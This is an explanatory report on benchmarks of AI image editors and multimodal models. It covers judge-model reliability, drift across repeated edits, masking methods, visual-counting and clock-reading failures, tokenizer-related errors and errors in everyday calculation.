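| Find the rule behind a pattern and apply it | Sometimes | 18% |
| Show effects that depend on specialist knowledge, such as chemistry | No | 66% |
| Mark the optimal path or the best selection of items to pack | No | 3.61 for the instruction |

How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to these results. Sunburst passed 66% of the 80 causal cases that depend on specialist knowledge, such as predicting a chemical reaction, but only 55% of the 40 in which it had to read from the picture what to change and by how much. The second group includes adjusting the reading on a display, for example by moving a pointer, which people can do without training. The difference is weak evidence, because the samples are small and Sunburst did better on the second kind of task in the temporal cases.

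### Real requests, and what has changed since 2025

The cases in these benchmarks come from researchers, who may not want the same edits as people with photographs to fix. In the study of everyday editing mentioned earlier, Taesiri and colleagues started from 82,976 requests that people had posted on Reddit for volunteers and freelancers. Human raters judged that the AI editors of early 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, could satisfy about a third of the requests. The editors did worse on precise requests than on open-ended ones. They often changed the faces of people and animals, and they added touch-ups that nobody had requested.

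Precise requests are probably harder for editors because fewer results count as correct. Many different pictures would satisfy someone who asks for a photograph to look "more dramatic". When someone asks for a stranger to be removed from a wedding photograph, almost every pixel outside the removed area should stay the same, and any other change is a mistake. Tests made up of creative requests will therefore tend to overstate how well an editor handles small corrections.

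The one-third figure is out of date, since each of those editors has had several successors. RISEBench++ gives some idea of how much editors have improved, because Yang and colleagues ran older OpenAI models on the same cases. GPT-Image-1, which OpenAI released to developers in April 2025, passed 31.8% of the cases. GPT-Image-1.5 passed 40.6%, GPT-Image-2 47.8%, and Sunburst 56.6%.

Preservation improved most between the first of these models and the last. Its average rose from 73.6 to 96.3, while the average for following the instruction rose from 53.4 to 68.1. If poor preservation caused a large share of the failures on real requests in 2025, a current editor should satisfy well over a third of those requests. This is an inference from a different set of tasks, and confirming it would require new human ratings on the Reddit requests.

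### How far judge models agree with people

Nearly all the scores from RISEBench++ and Edit-Compass come from a model judging pictures, so they are only as reliable as its judgments. Yang and colleagues checked their judge model's scores against the four annotators' marks for the 200 edits. They report a rank correlation of 0.84 for following the instruction, 0.61 for preservation and 0.41 for visual quality, where 1 means the model and the annotators ranked the pictures in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

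The low figure for quality is less alarming than it looks, because people gave full marks for quality to 183 of the 200 pictures, which left very few differences for a judge to detect. That explanation does not apply to preservation, where people saw faults in more than a third of the pictures. The judge's mark for preservation differed from theirs by 0.58 on average. When only a 5 counts as a pass, an error of one mark can turn a pass into a failure or the reverse.

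The second test in *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* examines the judges directly. It contains 2,251 pairs of edits, and five annotators agreed unanimously on the better edit in every pair, so the decisions should be easy. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge overall, agreed with the annotators on 83% of the pairs that tested instruction-following, 60% of those that tested preservation, and 45% of those that tested visual quality. Random guessing would score 50%. Gemini probably scored below that on visual quality because a judge gets no credit for giving both pictures the same mark.

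The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. When the researchers replaced another team's marking instructions with their own, the average agreement of one open-source judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, rose by about 13 percentage points. They also warn that scores may shift when a company updates the model that does the judging, so one month's pass rate may not be comparable with the next month's, even if the editor and test cases are the same.

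Model judges are much better at comparing editors than at assessing single pictures. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores for individual pictures had rank correlations of only 0.43 to 0.54 with people's scores. When they ranked the twelve editors by each judge's average score, the correlation rose to between 0.83 and 0.97. Averaging over many pictures cancels errors in both directions. The order of the editors on RISEBench++ is therefore fairly trustworthy where the gaps are large, as between Sunburst and the best open-source model.

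Training a judge on human ratings helps, at least on familiar material, but what the judge learns only partly carries over to other edits. The model that Xu and colleagues trained reached a correlation of 0.90 with human ratings on individual pictures from their own test, compared with 0.42 to 0.55 on four tests of single-picture edits that it had not seen in training.

Averaging cannot remove an error that always goes in the same direction. Taesiri and colleagues found that judge models, including OpenAI's o1, made different choices from people and may prefer AI edits to human ones. RISEBench++ and Edit-Compass compare AI editors only with one another, so a general preference for AI pictures would not necessarily change the editors' ranking. But it could raise all the editors' scores if the judge overlooks faults common in AI pictures.

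Judge models' weakness at assessing single pictures also limits how much a business can gain by having one choose among five edited versions of a product photograph. Results from RISE-Agent's verifier suggest that automatic checking already helps somewhat. But current judges do poorly at checking whether an edit left the rest of the image unchanged, and the business would most need them to catch faults such as a small unrequested change to a product or label.

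## Tests of repeated image edits

People usually ask for more than one edit. Each new edit starts from the editor's previous output, so any fault in one picture becomes part of the source for the next. In tests from 2026, the best editors carried out ten requests in a row and nearly every step looked right, but their pictures still drifted from the original.

### How drift builds up

In each round, a typical diffusion editor compresses the latest picture into a grid of numbers called a code, generates a new code, and decodes it into pixels. Many recent editors generate the new code with a type of network called a diffusion transformer.

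Compression loses some detail, so encoding and decoding a picture changes it slightly even without an edit. The transformer also has to reproduce the parts that nobody asked to change, and it may make a wall slightly darker. The next round starts from the darker wall, and an editor that receives only the latest picture has no record of the original shade to return to. Over many rounds, errors in the same direction add up, while random errors would partly cancel out. A wall that loses 1% of its brightness each time has lost almost 10% after ten rounds.

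Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?*, measured the two sources of error separately on FLUX.2 and Stable Diffusion 3, whose components outsiders can run individually. In one experiment, they passed the code through the transformer ten times without decoding it in between, each time with instructions to change nothing. In another, they encoded and decoded the picture ten times without the transformer. They then separated coarse patterns in the code, which carry colour, tone and overall structure, from fine patterns, which carry texture and outlines.

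The transformer caused most of the coarse drift. Compression added a steadier error that mattered more in the fine detail. Skipping the intermediate decoding and encoding preserved much of the fine detail but did less to stop the colours and structure from shifting. These results conflict with an earlier explanation that attributed drift mainly to repeated compression.

To correct coarse drift, Wang and colleagues adjusted the average and spread of the coarse patterns after each round to match a running average from earlier rounds. All four editors they tried drifted less on most measures, although the gains for Seedream 4.0 were small. Later tests by other teams gave mixed results. The correction raised one open-source editor's success rate over ten edits from 15% to 37%, but another's only from 12% to 16%. Coarse drift is therefore probably only part of the problem. The correction can also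 interfere with changes that the user wants, such as turning a black image white.

### Requests to change nothing

An editor told to leave a picture unchanged should return an identical picture, so any difference is an error. Wang and colleagues gave four editors this instruction ten times in a row on 120 photographs and illustrations. The table compares the tenth picture with the original and gives the range across six picture categories. Average pixel change runs from 0 to 1. Structural similarity is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 when local patterns no longer match.

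| Editor | Average pixel change | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 Klein 9B | 0.09–0.16 | 0.70–0.81 |
| Seedream 4.0 | 0.15–0.21 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Qwen Image 2.0 | 0.21–0.22 | 0.43–0.52 |
| SD3-UE | 0.41–0.52 | 0.01–0.08 |

SD3-UE, an editor based on Stable Diffusion 3, had lost almost all of the original picture by the tenth round. The mid-range scores are harder to interpret, because a slight zoom or shift changes nearly every pixel even though a person might consider the picture intact.

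*ACEdit* (Dorfman, Goren and colleagues, 2026) mixed real edits with requests to leave the image unchanged. In one fifteen-step sequence, two requests to "keep the image as is" followed each of five edits. FLUX.2 Klein gradually replaced the fine texture of an animal's fur with harsh lines and shifted the colours. The paper shows these sequences as pictures, without scores, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure it.

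Users often add "keep everything else the same" to a request. These experiments show that an editor can drift even when told only to preserve the picture. They don't compare requests with and without such a phrase, so it may still help. The rate of drift may differ in ordinary use, since Wang and colleagues noticed that pictures deteriorated faster under instructions to change nothing. They suggest including such instructions in training.

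### Faces over four edits

Small changes matter most in faces, where they can turn one person into another. Ren, Zhang and Xia measured this in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026), using face-recognition software that converts a face into a list of numbers. They compared the numbers for each edited face with the average for real photographs of the same person. The highest possible similarity score is 1.

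The edits included turning the person to the right, changing the background and lighting, adding sunglasses and zooming out. GPT-Image-2's score fell from about 0.71 to 0.53 after four edits, and the score of Google's Nano Banana 2 fell from 0.65 to 0.50.

Some of that 0.18 fall may come from the edits themselves, since sunglasses hide part of the face and zooming out makes it smaller. Across the whole study, GPT-Image-2 averaged about 0.71 on large faces but only 0.56 on faces less than a tenth of the picture's height. The fall may therefore overstate how much less recognisable the person became.

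The researchers work for Phota Labs, which sells a tool that stores a profile of a person's appearance and gives it to an image model at every edit. With this tool, GPT-Image-2's score fell only from 0.79 to 0.70 in the same test. If that comparison is fair, the requested changes explain at most about half of the fall without the tool, and the rest is avoidable drift. But the company was testing its own product, so an independent test would be more convincing.

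### Eight and ten edits in a row

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 sequences of eight edits each for *MTEdit*. A judge model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, scored every turn out of 10 for following the latest instruction and for consistency with the original picture. To judge consistency, it received the original, the current picture and all the instructions so far, so it could allow for requested changes. Two other models rated visual quality out of 5 without comparing the picture with the original.

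| Editor | Following instructions, turns 1 and 8 | Consistency with the original, turns 1, 4 and 8 | Visual quality, turns 1 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 9.75, 8.83 | 9.79, 9.06, 7.51 | 4.17, 4.05 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 9.65, 7.99 | 9.58, 8.53, 6.80 | 4.19, 4.20 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 9.02, 7.11 | 8.72, 7.82, 5.81 | 4.22, 4.17 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 9.30, 6.87 | 9.43, 7.51, 5.56 | 4.12, 4.05 |
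| Lance | 8.20, 0.00 | 8.39, 1.78, 0.00 | 4.18, 4.11 |

One scoring rule makes the decline look steeper. If an editor scores below 6 for instructions or consistency at any turn, it gets zero on both for the rest of the sequence. GPT-Image-2's average of 5.81 therefore includes zeros from sequences that had already failed, and a typical surviving picture scored higher. But the rule can't explain why consistency fell further than instruction-following, because it sets both to zero at the same time. GPT-Image-2's consistency score was 3% lower than its instruction score at the first turn and 18% lower by the eighth.

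The quality scores barely changed. Lance, an open-source model, had failed every sequence before the eighth turn, yet its pictures still scored 4.11 for quality, slightly higher than Nano Banana Pro's. Someone who saw only the final picture could easily think nothing had gone wrong.

*ConserveEdit* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an observation from work on Agent Banana, an editing agent, that unedited areas drift towards the generator's prior, meaning the kind of picture the model is most likely to draw. This plausibly explains why drifting pictures can still look good. For example, a person's crooked nose may become straighter with each round of edits, but a straight nose looks just as realistic. A quality check won't detect the change unless it compares the picture with the original.

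*On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (Zhao, Zhuo and Elhoseiny, 2026) reports much better results for the leading models. Its test, LME-Bench, has 100 sessions of ten edits each. In each session, six edits are local and four change the whole picture, for example its style or weather. GPT-4o judged every turn. A session counts as a success only if every turn follows its instruction and is consistent with the previous picture.

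| Editor | Sessions without a failure after 5 turns | After 10 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 98% | 96% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 100% | 91% |
| Nano Banana | 66% | 56% |
| FireRed-Image-Edit | 57% | 15% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 43% | 3% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 48% | 1% |

OpenAI's models improved greatly in the year or so between GPT-Image-1 and GPT-Image-2. But GPT-Image-2 could score 96% and still drift, because LME-Bench compares each picture with the previous one, while MTEdit compares it with the original. Ten changes that are each too small to fail a turn can add up to a different face. The two tests also use different judges, edits and scoring rules, so the choice of comparison picture may not explain the whole difference in results.

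A result from Dorfman and colleagues also suggests that this choice matters. Zhao and colleagues trained an open-source editor, FLUX.2 Klein Base, to resist drift, and its ten-turn success rate on LME-Bench rose from 12% to 38%. Dorfman and colleagues ran the released version on their own test, EdiVal-10, which has 252 sequences of ten local edits to real photographs. After the tenth edit, the judge rated the whole picture on how well the editor had kept everything the instructions didn't ask to change. On a scale of 1 to 5, the trained editor scored 1.29 and the untrained one scored 1.08. The comparison is imperfect because Dorfman and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and they ran it at low resolution and enlarged the results.

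Dorfman and colleagues found that existing models can maintain visual quality over long sequences of edits when each edit replaces both the subject and the background. Most of the content is then new, so few old errors carry over. Removing objects one at a time is harder because the rest of the scene has to stay the same through every edit. In a sequence of ten removals from a picture of a garage, their own editor left the walls, floor and workbench intact, while all the other methods they compared visibly damaged the scene.

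### Training editors on their own output

Both teams attribute much of the problem to training. Editing models usually learn from clean source pictures, but from the second round onwards they edit their own output, which has flaws absent from the training data. A model may preserve those flaws as if they belonged to the scene, or make them worse.

To test this idea, Zhao and colleagues trained editors on pictures that the same editors had already processed several times. They trained each editor to respond to a degraded picture as it did to the clean original. Ten-turn success on LME-Bench rose from 3% to 44% for Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 and from 15% to 52% for FireRed-Image-Edit. Both editors still failed in roughly half of the sessions.

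Dorfman and colleagues had their editor carry out ten edits in a row during training, while a second model, the teacher, guided it towards the result of applying all the requested changes to the original at once. On EdiVal-10, the judge's score for preserving unedited content rose from 3.03 to 3.85 out of 5, and the editor followed instructions about as well as before. When the teacher received the previous edited picture as well as the original, the preservation score fell to 2.81, lower than before this training. This supports the view that errors spread when an editor learns to treat a flawed picture as the correct source.

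Giving the editor itself access to the original image raised the preservation score further, to 4.08, but the score for following instructions fell from 3.38 to 2.80 because the editor undid earlier changes. For example, a stool it had turned yellow at the third edit was blue again by the sixth. An editor also needs a record of which changes the user requested, since the original image doesn't contain that information.

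Users can apply the teacher's approach by returning to the original image and putting all their changes into a single request, which leaves fewer rounds for errors to build up. However, the editor then has to make every change correctly at once, and the user can't choose the next change after seeing the last one.

### Confining changes to a mask

A more direct remedy, mentioned earlier, is to paste the old pixels back everywhere outside a chosen area, or mask. For each pixel, the software calculates:

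new value = W × edited value + (1 − W) × previous value

W is 1 well inside the mask and 0 outside it, with a gradual transition at the edge. Pixels outside the mask keep exactly the same values after any number of rounds, whatever the image model produces.

Jiang and colleagues tested masking with Qwen-Image-Edit on 1,053 edits from MagicBrush, a dataset in which people have marked the area each edit should affect. Without a mask, a single request changed the pixels outside the marked area by roughly a quarter of the full brightness range. The change was about 8% on a smaller sample at a higher resolution, which suits the model better. With a mask, those pixels did not change. A single edit with a mask gave most of the benefit, without repeated attempts or elaborate checks.

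The method depends on a good mask, and few users want to draw one for every request. Masks that software made automatically matched the human ones poorly. On average, the area they shared was only 31% of the total area the two masks covered. A mask that is too large can include a face or a sign that the user wanted to keep, which the model may then redraw.

To measure this risk, the researchers selected 90 edits with a face or some text close to the edited area. With automatic masks, masking alone changed a protected face or piece of text in 48% of cases. The researchers chose cases where damage was likely, so this isn't the failure rate for ordinary edits. With hand-drawn masks, masking alone met the researchers' definition of success 80% of the time.

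ConserveEdit adds three acceptance tests. Before editing, it records the faces, text and background it must preserve. It then generates several candidate edits, applies the mask and accepts a candidate only if protected content stays within set limits, the edit makes measurable progress towards the request, and the picture quality is high enough. If no candidate passes, it returns to the previous picture and tries again, for example by shrinking the mask to exclude a face. It always compares protected content with the original picture. If it compared with the latest picture instead, small changes could each pass and accumulate, as they can on LME-Bench.

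Many editing agents use a single overall score, in which a big improvement in one respect can hide damage in another. Suppose the software measures progress and damage from 0 to 1, and requires at least 0.02 of progress and at most 0.02 of damage. If the combined score is progress minus ten times damage, an edit with 0.50 of progress and 0.03 of damage gets +0.20 and passes, although the damage is over the limit. An edit with 0.10 of progress and 0.02 of damage gets −0.10 and fails, although it meets both requirements. Jiang and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, no weight on damage makes a combined score give the same decisions as separate tests.

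On the 90 difficult edits, ConserveEdit reduced violations from 48% to 2%. Its "constrained success" rate was 53%, compared with 23% for a masked system that used a combined score. That system kept violations to 4%, but it did so by returning the original picture unchanged 68% of the time. ConserveEdit's separate tests identified which face or piece of text was at risk, so it could adjust the mask and try again.

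ConserveEdit returned the picture unchanged in 32% of the difficult cases, and in at least 13% it accepted an edit that did not move the picture towards the request. The 53% success rate is generous, because an edit counted as a success if an automatic measure detected any movement in the right direction. Nobody checked whether people would accept the results. Every edit that ConserveEdit had accepted failed a stricter check for visible seams at the edge of the mask. The system also needs up to eight attempts for each request.

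Masks work best for local changes. They offer little protection when someone asks to relight a room or brighten a whole photograph, because nearly every pixel should change. A mask alone could not have preserved the hand in Tom May's picture, for instance. Even for local edits, shadows and reflections may fall outside the mask. Jiang and colleagues allow a small margin for them, but a lamp's reflection in a distant window would remain after the lamp was removed.

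The guarantee about pixels outside the mask holds for any editor, but the success rates come from one editor, one dataset and at most two rounds of refinement per request. They don't measure how well the system would handle ten different requests in a row. Each new request also adds to the area the software may change, so the guarantee covers less of the picture as the session goes on.

### OpenAI's claim about Images 2.5

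OpenAI says Images 2.5 is better at preserving pictures and earlier edits, but it gave no figures. The scores above for four, eight and ten edits come from the previous model, GPT-Image-2, so they can't be used to confirm or refute this. Sunburst's 39% on the multi-edit cases of RISEBench++ can't be used either, because those cases also test reasoning.

The large improvement between OpenAI's two earlier models makes further progress plausible. LME-Bench could hardly detect further progress, because GPT-Image-2 already succeeds in 96% of its sessions. A better test would run GPT-Image-2 and the newer model on the same long sequences and compare every picture with the original, as MTEdit does. GPT-Image-2 scores 5.81 for consistency at MTEdit's eighth turn, which leaves plenty of room for a better model to score higher.

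## Tests of everyday tasks on pictures, text and documents

When an edited picture comes out wrong, the model may have misread the original or been unable to draw the result. Tests that ask for an answer in words separate these causes, because the model doesn't have to draw anything. Models from 2025 and early 2026 got many such questions wrong, including some that most people would find easy, and they made similar mistakes with plain text. These models are all older than GPT-6 Astra, so their scores are better evidence of how the failures arise than of how often the newest models fail.

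### Reading a clock

To read an analog clock, a model has to judge the angles of two hands and tell the hands apart. Fu, González and colleagues (2025) suggested in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time* that models struggle because their training pictures show too few different times. Watch advertisements, for example, nearly always show about ten past ten. The researchers examined whether extra training would solve the problem for GPT-4.1 and found that models were getting better at reading clocks, but tests with different clocks still showed limits in how well they could generalise.

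*State Beyond Appearance* (2026) reports a controlled clock-reading test from April 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro, then one of the leading models, read 22% of the clocks to within one minute and 41% to within five. Its average error was 63 minutes, so the other 59% of readings must have been off by at least 103 minutes on average. The model must often have got the hour wrong, perhaps by mixing up the hands, because slightly misjudging an angle can't explain errors that large.

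After training aimed at reading dials, Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open-source model, read 67% of the clocks to within one minute, up from 17% and far above Gemini's score. The weakness is therefore not a fixed limit of such models, although the trained model still misread a third of the clocks by more than a minute.

By November 2026, researchers were using GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and a specialised clock reader to check whether AI-generated clocks were readable, as *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) describes. This suggests they consider newer general models good enough to be useful for this task, but it doesn't measure how accurate those models are.

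### Counting legs and stripes

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) changed one detail in pictures of familiar things, giving a puma five legs, for example, or an Adidas shoe four stripes. They then asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, but their average accuracy on the altered pictures was 17%.

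| Pictures | What the researchers changed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | Added a leg | 2% |
| Game boards | Added or removed a row or column | 2% |
| Car and shoe logos | Changed the number of stripes, circles or other parts | 6% |
| National flags | Added or removed a star or stripe | 9% |
| Patterned grids | Changed the marks in one cell | 22% |
| Chess and xiangqi boards | Removed or replaced one piece | 26% |
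| Optical illusions | Altered half of them so that the usual answer was wrong | 51% |

The illusion questions had only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Without them, the average falls to 11%. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96% on the benchmark, so some of the questions were hard for people too.

The models' mistakes were systematic. Three-quarters of their answers matched the usual number for the familiar object, such as four legs for a puma. Repeating each experiment five times changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point. In this, the models resemble the hypothetical model Gap, which fails the same tasks every time, so asking again would rarely have helped.

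These failures arise from the way such models combine pictures and text. A typical multimodal model has a vision encoder that turns the picture into lists of numbers. A language model then uses those numbers and the question to predict the answer one token at a time. Its training text includes many sentences that say or imply that pumas have four legs. Once the model recognises a puma, "four" becomes a very likely next token, and the evidence in the picture may be too weak to change that.

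Several of Vo and colleagues' experiments support this explanation.

- They trained a simple classifier on the output of vision encoders, and it got the leg-counting task right 95% of the time. The extra leg was therefore visible in the numbers that the language model received. Outsiders can't inspect the encoders of the commercial models in the same way, so for them this evidence is indirect.
- Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%. With fewer clues to the object's identity, the models gave the usual answer about half as often.
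- Writing the name of the object on the picture, such as "Adidas", lowered accuracy by two to six percentage points. The name added nothing about the number of stripes, but it strengthened the association with three.

The expectation can also come from the picture itself. The researchers invented the patterned grids, so they were new to the models, yet 43% of the models' answers matched the pattern in the surrounding cells.

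The models barely improved when they were told to double-check their answers or rely only on the image, or when they were shown examples of five-legged pumas. However, *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) reports that prompts pointing to the relevant part of the picture could remove the bias in two open-source models. But a user who knows which part to point to has usually already noticed what is odd about it.

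Familiar patterns can affect drawing as well as counting. While preparing their pictures, Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, and it often drew the usual four. In both tasks, the model does worst when the picture or the request departs from what is common. That could matter more in a medical scan, for example, where the unusual detail may be the reason for the scan.

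### Matching shapes and following lines

Learned expectations can't explain every visual mistake. Models also often get children's tangled-line puzzles wrong, and these puzzles have no famous answer for a model to remember.

For *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 388 questions that need little language or knowledge. They took the task types from textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development, then had annotators write questions about similar pictures from the internet. One task is to choose which of several shapes fits a gap, and another is to find where a winding line ends. Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, averaged 49.7% over three runs. GPT-5.2 came second with 34.4%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%.

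| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow curves that cross one another | 100% | 83% | 56% |
| Match the ends of tangled lines | 90% | 13% | 32% |
| Count the blocks in a 3D stack | 100% | 21% | 16% |
| Find the picture that differs from the rest | 88% | 56% | 9% |
| Find the two identical pictures | 80% | 15% | 9% |
| Continue a logical pattern | 100% | 68% | 68% |

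The researchers also gave 20 of the questions to 20 children at each of the ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most of the models scored below the average three-year-old, and Gemini scored about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds. The comparison with adults on the full test is much more reliable, because all the children came from one school and a 20-point gap on 20 questions is only four questions.

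Chen, Xie and colleagues attribute the failures to the models' reliance on words. A person can compare two outlines directly, but a model may reduce each one to a description, such as "a shoulder on the left", that fits several of the options. In one puzzle, the model had to follow lines from three pieces of rubbish to three bins. It described each route turn by turn, switched to the wrong line where two lines crossed, and swapped the bins for the plastic cup and the apple core. This explanation is based on the models' written reasoning, which may not match the computation that produced the answer.

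The researchers also let image models draw their answers, for example by tracing the route through a maze, but this didn't fix the problem. Nano Banana Pro solved 18% of a slightly smaller set of questions and none of the mazes.

These results also help explain why judge models are poor at checking preservation. A judge has to spot small differences between two nearly identical pictures, and the best model here picked out the odd picture only 56% of the time.

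### The car wash

A familiar association can also conflict with the facts in everyday questions without pictures. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) describes a question posted by a Mastodon user called Kevin, who wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk, which would have left him at the car wash without his car.

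The question contains a strong cue, the short distance, but leaves the important fact unstated. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026) calls the resulting error salience bias and cites replies from Gemini and DeepSeek as examples. Both replies recommended walking and listed reasons, and one included a remark that the question was trickier than it sounded.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested how seven models weighed the distance against the unstated fact. The researchers worded the car-wash question six ways, added "Final:" at the end, and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word. Six models gave "walk" the higher probability in every wording, with average odds ranging from about 9 to 1 to about a million to 1. Across this and two similar scenarios, those six models answered only 9 of 108 prompts correctly. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, gave "drive" the higher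 probability in every car-wash wording and answered 16 of 18 prompts correctly overall.

The researchers then varied the distance and compared the car wash with a coffee shop. It makes sense to walk to a nearby coffee shop and drive to a distant one, but for a car wash the answer should be "drive" at any distance. None of the seven models behaved that way. Their preference for walking fell with distance in much the same pattern for both destinations, and mentioning a car wash only shifted each model towards driving by a roughly constant amount. GPT-OSS-120B therefore gave the right answer at 100 metres even though distance still influenced it. A model like that could still fail in a new scenario with a stronger cue.

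This method leaves the model no room to reason before it answers, and the right instructions can make a large difference. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, given only instructions to reason in a set series of steps, recommended driving, the correct answer, in all 20 trials and in all 100 trials of a follow-up. When the researchers placed the same instructions inside two longer prompts, the model succeeded in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other.

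In the second of these conditions, seven replies mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of those seven recommended driving. Sonnet 4.6 could evidently solve the problem, but it sometimes gave the wrong answer even when it stated the decisive fact. The test therefore measures reliability more than knowledge.

### Letters, tokens and the zero-error horizon

Some failures on short texts come from how the model receives the text. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list. If it splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", the model receives three numbers, and the number for "berry" doesn't show that this token contains two r's. The model can learn the spelling only indirectly, for example from training texts that spell words out.

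To count the r's, the model must therefore recall how each token is spelled and add up the results, whereas a person can look at the letters. Putting a space between the letters usually gives each one its own token, so the model only has to count the r's.

The same problem affects digits and brackets. OpenAI's published tokenizers group up to three digits together, so they would split 11000 into "110" and "00". To determine whether 11000 contains an even number of 1s, a model must know which digits are in each group.

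GPT-5.2 got this question wrong. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, found the error by searching systematically for the smallest problem of each type that the model failed. He calls the largest size up to which a model makes no mistakes its zero-error horizon:

zero-error horizon = the largest n for which the model solves every problem of size n or smaller

One task is to classify strings of 0s and 1s by whether the number of 1s is even or odd, with the string's length as the size of the problem. GPT-5.2 correctly classified all 30 strings of length one to four. At length five, it misclassified 11000, which has two 1s, as having an odd number. A single mistake is enough to fail a length, so the model's horizon is 4.

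An accuracy score could easily hide this error. If 11000 were the only mistake among the 62 strings of up to five digits, the model would score 98%. A tester who tried 20 of the 62 at random would miss the mistake about two times in three.

Sato also measured horizons for other problems. For multiplication, where a problem's size is the larger of the two numbers, GPT-5.2's horizon was 126. It got all 15,876 products up to 126 × 126 correct, but answered 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82. For checking whether brackets balance, its horizon was 10. It accepted a string of 11 brackets as balanced, though an odd number of brackets can never balance.

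Sato did not let the model use tools, and for multiplication he told it to answer with only the number. Few people could multiply 127 by 82 in their heads either, and giving the model a calculator would fix the problem. But the bracket question is easy for anyone who counts, and in January 2026 a version of GPT-5.2 that reasons before answering still often got it wrong in the ordinary web interface.

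The horizon is sensitive to isolated errors but unreliable for ranking models, because one mistake on a small problem can lower it however well the model does elsewhere. Among the open-source Qwen2.5 models, the 3-billion-parameter version was more accurate at multiplication than the 1.5-billion version, but its horizon was 15, compared with 20 for the smaller model. Rewording the prompt alone moved the 14-billion version's horizon from 26 to 43. Sato therefore recommends testing several prompts and using the lowest result where mistakes have serious consequences.

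A horizon also doesn't guarantee correct answers within it. Sato had the model pick the most likely token at every step, while most products pick tokens partly at random, so a user could see an error on a problem the model solved in his test. Evidence of failure is firmer, because anyone can rerun a failed example and check it.

### Everyday calculations and faulty questions

In *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues tested five models on 500 everyday calculations about matters such as savings, health, building and physics. They entered the questions through the companies' own websites in October 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 63.0% right, Grok 4 62.8%, DeepSeek V3.2 52.0%, ChatGPT-5 49.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45.2%.

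One question was how much $50,000 would grow to in 18 months at 5% a year, compounded weekly. The right answer is $53,892.27. ChatGPT-5's answer was $16.38 too high and DeepSeek's was $1.82 too low. Both scored zero because the test required an exact match after rounding. Rounding or precision caused 35% of all the errors in the test, and counting those errors as correct answers would have raised the average score from 54% to about 70%.

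Another third of the errors were arithmetic mistakes, which are harder to excuse. In a lottery where six balls are drawn from 76, the chance of matching five is 1 in 520,521, but ChatGPT-5 gave 1 in 401,397 because it miscalculated the number of possible draws by a factor of ten. A short computer program would have avoided this. The researchers recommend having the model plan the calculation and a calculator carry it out.

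The scores warrant considerable caution. The researchers left out the most trivial questions and reported no score for people. Most of the researchers work for Omni Calculator, which makes online calculators and so has an interest in showing that chatbots calculate badly. The company's calculators also supplied the correct answers.

Some of the questions are also open to dispute. One gives four properties of a metal composite and asks for its "stress concentration factor". ChatGPT-5 replied that it had too little information, which the researchers marked as a refusal. But this factor depends on the shape of the part, such as whether it has a hole, and the question gives no shape. The model's reply looks more defensible than the official answer of 1.3924. The official answer to another question, about retirement savings, assumes that monthly deposits earn nothing until the end of each year,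 which the question does not make clear.

Such questions make it hard to tell whether the model or the test is at fault. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow and colleagues revised fifteen older benchmarks to remove ambiguous questions and wrong answers in the key, so that any remaining error should be the model's. They call the revised versions "platinum" benchmarks.

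This kind of cleaning matters most when scores are high. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, a model that never makes a mistake will score 97%. Developers may then dismiss the last few percent as noise, even if another model with a similar score is making real mistakes. Having 3% faulty questions hardly affects a comparison of weak models, but it makes the benchmark useless for finding out whether a model fails once in 100 times or once in 1,000.

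Cleaning a benchmark by removing ambiguous questions makes errors easier to attribute, but the benchmark then can't test whether a model asks what the user means. A reliable model should ask, because real requests are often ambiguous. When Josephina's PDF contained two versions of section 4, for example, ChatGPT didn't ask which one she meant.

### Editing documents over many steps

Editing documents poses the same problem as editing images. A model often rewrites the whole file to change one part, and any mistake in copying the rest becomes an unrequested change. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how this damage builds up when nobody checks the work between steps.

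The DELEGATE-52 benchmark covers 52 kinds of work, including accounting, subtitles, recipes and computer code. Each task has two steps, and the second should undo the first. In one task, the model splits a charity's accounts into a separate file for each type of expense. In a new session, it is then given those files and told to merge them into one file in order of date. If it makes no mistakes, the result contains the same information as the original. Ten such round trips make 20 steps, and testers can use the original as an exact standard for checking the result.

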